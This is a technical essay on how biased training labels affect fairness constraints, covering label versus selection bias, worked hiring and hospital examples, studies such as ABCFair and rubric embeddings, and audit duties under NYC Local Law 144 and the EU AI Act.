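A fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, so it usually worsens the fit to the training labels. This is the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But the constrained classifier can still be more accurate on the target, the outcome that the labels are meant to record.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 500 have strong applications and 500 have weak ones. Of the strong applicants, 80% would do the job well, compared with 20% of the weak ones. The best classifier accepts the strong applicants and classifies 80% of people correctly. In the past, managers recognised every suitable applicant in A but missed a random half of those in B. The records for B therefore list 200 of the strong applicants and 50 of the weak ones as suitable.

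The table shows the classifier that best fits these records under each constraint.

| Constraint | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal true positive rates | 500 | 500 | 72.5% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | 500 | 500 | 72.5% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | 600 | 500 | 67.5% | 75% |

Without a constraint, the classifier rejects everyone in B, because only 40% of the strong applicants there have a positive label. Requiring equal true positive rates prevents this, because the classifier could then reject all of B only by also rejecting all of A, where most strong applicants have a positive label. The constraint lowers accuracy by 5 points when measured against the recorded labels, but raises it by 15 points when measured against the correct ones.

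If the managers' records were correct and B had half as many suitable applicants, the column based on those records would show the true results. The same constraint would then cause a 5-point loss and make the firm accept 300 unsuitable people in B.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove when requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier. For label bias alone, their conditions are:

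- The best classifier accepts the same share of each group.
- It is wrong equally often in both groups, and its mistakes are evenly spread. Together with the previous condition, this means that the base rates are equal.
- The labels in A are accurate, and the only errors in B are positives that somebody mislabelled at random.
- 2rm(1 − η) < 1 − 2η, where r is B's share of the population, m is the share of B's positives that the records miss, and η is the best classifier's error rate.

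The last line is a simplified form of Blum and Stangl's inequality. In the example, its two sides are 0.4 and 0.6, so the constraint works. It would stop working if managers missed more than three-quarters of B's suitable applicants, because rejecting everyone in both groups would then fit the records better. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and describe their model as stylised.

Equalised odds does worse because it also uses the false positive rate, which the missed positives distort. When the classifier accepts B's strong applicants, B's recorded false positive rate is 300/750, or 0.40, compared with 0.20 in A. To equalise the two rates, the classifier has to accept some weak applicants in A and reject some strong ones, which lowers its accuracy for A from 80% to 70%.

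Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity also fails under label bias, but their model does not imply this. Label errors do not change the share of each group that a given classifier accepts, and in the example, requiring parity selects the right classifier.

They also show that reweighting can work. Counting each recorded positive in B three times gives B the same recorded base rate as A. The estimated chance of being suitable is then 67% for B's strong applicants and 25% for its weak ones, compared with true figures of 80% and 20%. With a cut-off of 50%, the firm makes the right decisions, but with a cut-off of 70% it would reject everyone in B. Reweighting also fails in some cases where the data have both label bias and selection bias, although requiring equal true positive rates can still recover the best classifier.

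### Matching the constraint to the kind of bias

Selection bias needs a different remedy from label bias. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each group are suitable. If the records mislabel half of group B's suitable people, all 400 are still in the file, and a classifier that accepts 40% of each group can still select them. If half of the 400 are missing from the file instead, only 200 of the remaining 800 people are suitable. Accepting 40% of those 800 means accepting 320 people, at least 120 of them unsuitable.

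Favier and colleagues prove more generally that, when the true base rates are equal, minimising the gap in acceptance rates suits label bias but can overshoot under selection bias. They use this result to explain simulations from *Unlocking fairness* (Wick, Tristan and colleagues, 2019). Wick and colleagues generated artificial data in which the groups had equal base rates and people with the same features had the same chance of a positive label. They then added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias and trained several models on the resulting data.

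On the clean data, the models' fairness rose together with their performance, measured by the F1-score, which combines the true positive rate with the positive predictive value. Under selection bias, most of the fairness methods went wrong. The exception was a model that learned from the biased labels but measured its acceptance rates on a separate, representative sample of people. That sample needed no labels, so a developer could often obtain such a sample.

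In the simulations, an ordinary model's accuracy on the biased labels first fell and then rose as label bias grew, so high accuracy on recorded labels does not show that they are unbiased. With extreme bias, a person's group alone almost determines the recorded label, which makes the label easy to predict.

The evidence on reweighting is less clear. Favier and colleagues show mathematically that the usual method corrects a form of selection bias, not label bias. In their simulations, however, it did worse than expected on selection bias, and they could not fully explain why.

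Their theory also suggests a way to tell the two kinds of bias apart when people with the same features have the same true chance of a positive outcome in both groups. Label bias that only misses positives multiplies B's rates by a constant, while selection bias multiplies B's odds. In the table, A's records are accurate.

| Features | Positive in A | Positive in B if the records miss a third of positives | Positive in B if half of the positives are not in the file |
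|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| Moderate | 50% | 33% | 33% |

Moderate cases look the same either way, so only the strong cases can help tell the two possibilities apart. A real difference between the groups could produce either pattern, so this check helps only after other evidence has made one unlikely.

### A test with two sets of real labels

Artificial data can be made to suit a theory. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) instead used a real dataset of 856 students with two labels for each student: a person's guess about how the student did at school and the actual result. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using a range of fairness methods, and tested them on both labels.

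Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the actual results, so a developer who chose a method by the usual benchmark could have picked one of the poorer ones.

This is better evidence than a simulation because people made the biased guesses and no researcher chose the errors. But it is one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

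### When the same constraint does harm

Blum and Stangl's result assumes that label errors go in only one direction. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* tested errors in both directions by reversing a random 30% of the women's labels in the Adult income data and leaving the men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates then reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women. The false positive rate rose from 47% to 84% for men and from 53% to 78% for women.

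Suppose half of group A and half of group B are truly positive, and a classifier flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in each. If 30% of B's labels are reversed, three in ten of its recorded positives are actually negative. B's recorded true positive rate is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.59, compared with 0.80 for A. The classifier is fair but violates the constraint. It could satisfy the constraint by flagging nearly everyone, since both rates would then approach 1.

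The paper also gives a formula for the true gap when a classifier satisfies equalised odds on biased records:

true gap in true positive rates = |m_A − m_B| × |TPR − FPR|

For the hospital this is 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5 points, the gap found earlier when the classifier flagged 10 of the 100 hidden positives. The formula applies only if the classifier flags hidden positives no more often than other people recorded as negative. That condition is hard to reconcile with the paper's own assumption that label errors are random within each group. If they were, the classifier would flag hidden positives as often as recorded positives, and the gap would be zero. A developer therefore needs to know which people the records miss, as well as how many.

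### More data can widen the gap

Some automated data-collection methods check which group has worse results and request more labels accordingly. Li and colleagues tested such methods on the Adult data. They simulated a target by changing women's labels from low to high income until equal shares of women and men were labeled high-income, but gave the methods only the original labels.

Measured against those labels, the classifier was more accurate for women than for men, and one fairness method appeared to reduce the difference as it collected more data. Measured against the simulated target, the classifier was less accurate for women and the difference grew, so the method had misidentified the disadvantaged group.

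This can happen because a group with few recorded positives is easy to classify. The records listed about a tenth of the women and a third of the men as having a high income. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for 90% of women according to the records, but for only 67% according to the simulated target.

The researchers found the same pattern in 1,471 Twitter posts. About ten people had judged whether each post was offensive, and the researchers kept only the judgement of the person most biased against African American English. They then compared it with a more careful label from an earlier study. Here too, the collection strategy that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the more careful ones. Both tests use severe label bias, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

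### When to leave out an input

Developers often give a model every available input, expecting the useless ones to have no effect. This is usually sensible when the labels are accurate. In the diabetes study described earlier, for example, adding race and ethnicity corrected the model's estimates. But when the label is biased, an input can improve the model's predictions of the label and worsen its predictions of the target.

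Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition for leaving an input out. Let V be the input and x the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in V, dropping V reduces the average squared error on the target when, on average over x,

Cov(Y, V | x) and Cov(Y*, V | x) have opposite signs

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Dropping V also helps if V affects the prediction but has zero covariance with the target.

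Their main example is a person's neighbourhood. Suppose police catch half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another, and residents with a criminal record commit an average of six offences a year in both. If one person from each district was arrested twice last year, that suggests about four offences by the person in the heavily policed district and eight by the other.

If people's offending tends to move halfway back towards the average, the person in the heavily policed district will commit about five offences next year, leading to 2.5 arrests. The other will commit about seven, leading to 1.75 arrests. A model given the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who is likely to commit fewer offences. A model given only the past arrests will rate them equally, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

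The developer can calculate the covariance with the label from the data, but has to assume the covariance with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. They trained two models to predict rearrest, one using age and past arrests and the other also using whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They then tested both models against simulated offending.

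The simpler model did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than people arrested elsewhere with the same age and number of past arrests. The other model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice between the models therefore depends on outside evidence about offending, such as surveys.

The test on health data was firmer because the data included a measure of illness. The researchers trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one that left out 22 of those inputs, which described past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions.

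### Inputs chosen by experts

Developers usually convert essays and reference letters into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the text but have no obvious meaning, so checking these inputs one at a time is impractical. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose replacing these numbers with scores on a rubric of criteria that experts consider relevant.

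The study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. It treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the ground truth, then created label bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's. The average change ranged from 0 to 2.5 points in each direction.

The ordinary embeddings revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), and a model trained on them learned the bias. At the highest level of bias, the researchers' formula implies that changing an application's gender cues from female to male would raise its predicted score by about 3.9 points. Almost no women remained in the top 20%. Removing names, pronouns and similar cues only partly hid gender, and a model could still predict it from the edited documents with an AUC of 0.81.

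The researchers worked with the admissions staff to develop a rubric of 396 criteria, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had language models rate every application on them. Models trained on these ratings showed almost no gender bias of this kind at any level of label bias. They selected more women than the alternatives did, and the applicants they selected had higher original scores. The rubric predicted the original scores more accurately than the embeddings did, although the embeddings were better at predicting the biased scores.

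The test conditions favored the method in two ways. The artificial bias depended only on gender, so inputs with little information about gender cannot pass on much of it. The admissions officers had also based their scores largely on the criteria in the rubric. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can still distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service and the officers undervalue women, for example, the model may learn to undervalue public service. The researchers also suggest using rubrics in hiring but have not tested them there.

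### What an audit report should state

Readers cannot judge a finding or its remedy from a table of error rates alone, so the report should also give the five items below. They are filled in for the hospital example, using invented test results.

| Item | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Target | Having the illness, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it |
| Label and its origin | A diagnosis in the notes, which requires a doctor to order a test |
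| Suspected direction of error | Missed cases in group B, with few false diagnoses in either group |
| Tipping point | If a gap of 5 points counts as unfair and A's notes are complete, the finding of equal true positive rates could be wrong from 20 missed cases in B and must be wrong from 114 |
| Explanation the evidence favours | Biased records: tests on 140 randomly chosen undiagnosed patients in B found 20 who were ill, which suggests about 100 missed cases |

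The estimate of 100 falls between the two tipping points, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the classifier is unfair. The auditor can check which of the 20 patients the classifier flagged. If it flagged 2 of them, it probably flagged about 10 of the 100, which would make its true positive rate for B about 0.63 rather than 0.80. The auditor should also test a sample from group A, since the comparison assumes that nobody is missing there.

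Requiring equal true positive rates on the records would change nothing, because the classifier already has them. It flagged 80% of diagnosed patients but only 10% of the undiagnosed patients it was tested on, so doctors did not miss people at random. The hospital needs correct labels for more of the patients doctors tend to miss, so that a new model can learn what their illness looks like.

If the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, the report should state that and describe the data that would decide between them. It should also give the direction of any gap. Ajarra and Basu criticise measures that report only the size of a disparity in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), because readers need to know which group is at a disadvantage.

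### What two laws require

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of people who score above the median.

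The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so calculating it requires no label. If a tool selected 38% of one group and 31% of another, the ratio would be 0.82 however biased the records were. The rules require the summary to explain where the audit data came from, but not what the tool's training label was, how it might be wrong or why the ratio is low. They also set no minimum ratio. The required categories don't include age, so a tool trained on the callbacks in the résumé experiment could reject older applicants without the audit showing it.

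Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, university admissions and lending. Developers must manage how they collect and label data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for gaps and for biases likely to cause discrimination. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

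These duties cover much of the first three items in the table. A developer who used cost to represent illness, for instance, would have to state that assumption and examine it for bias. But Article 10 doesn't prescribe a fairness metric, a tipping point or a comparison of rival explanations, and it doesn't require the developer to publish the analysis. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so developers need to check the date for their own system.
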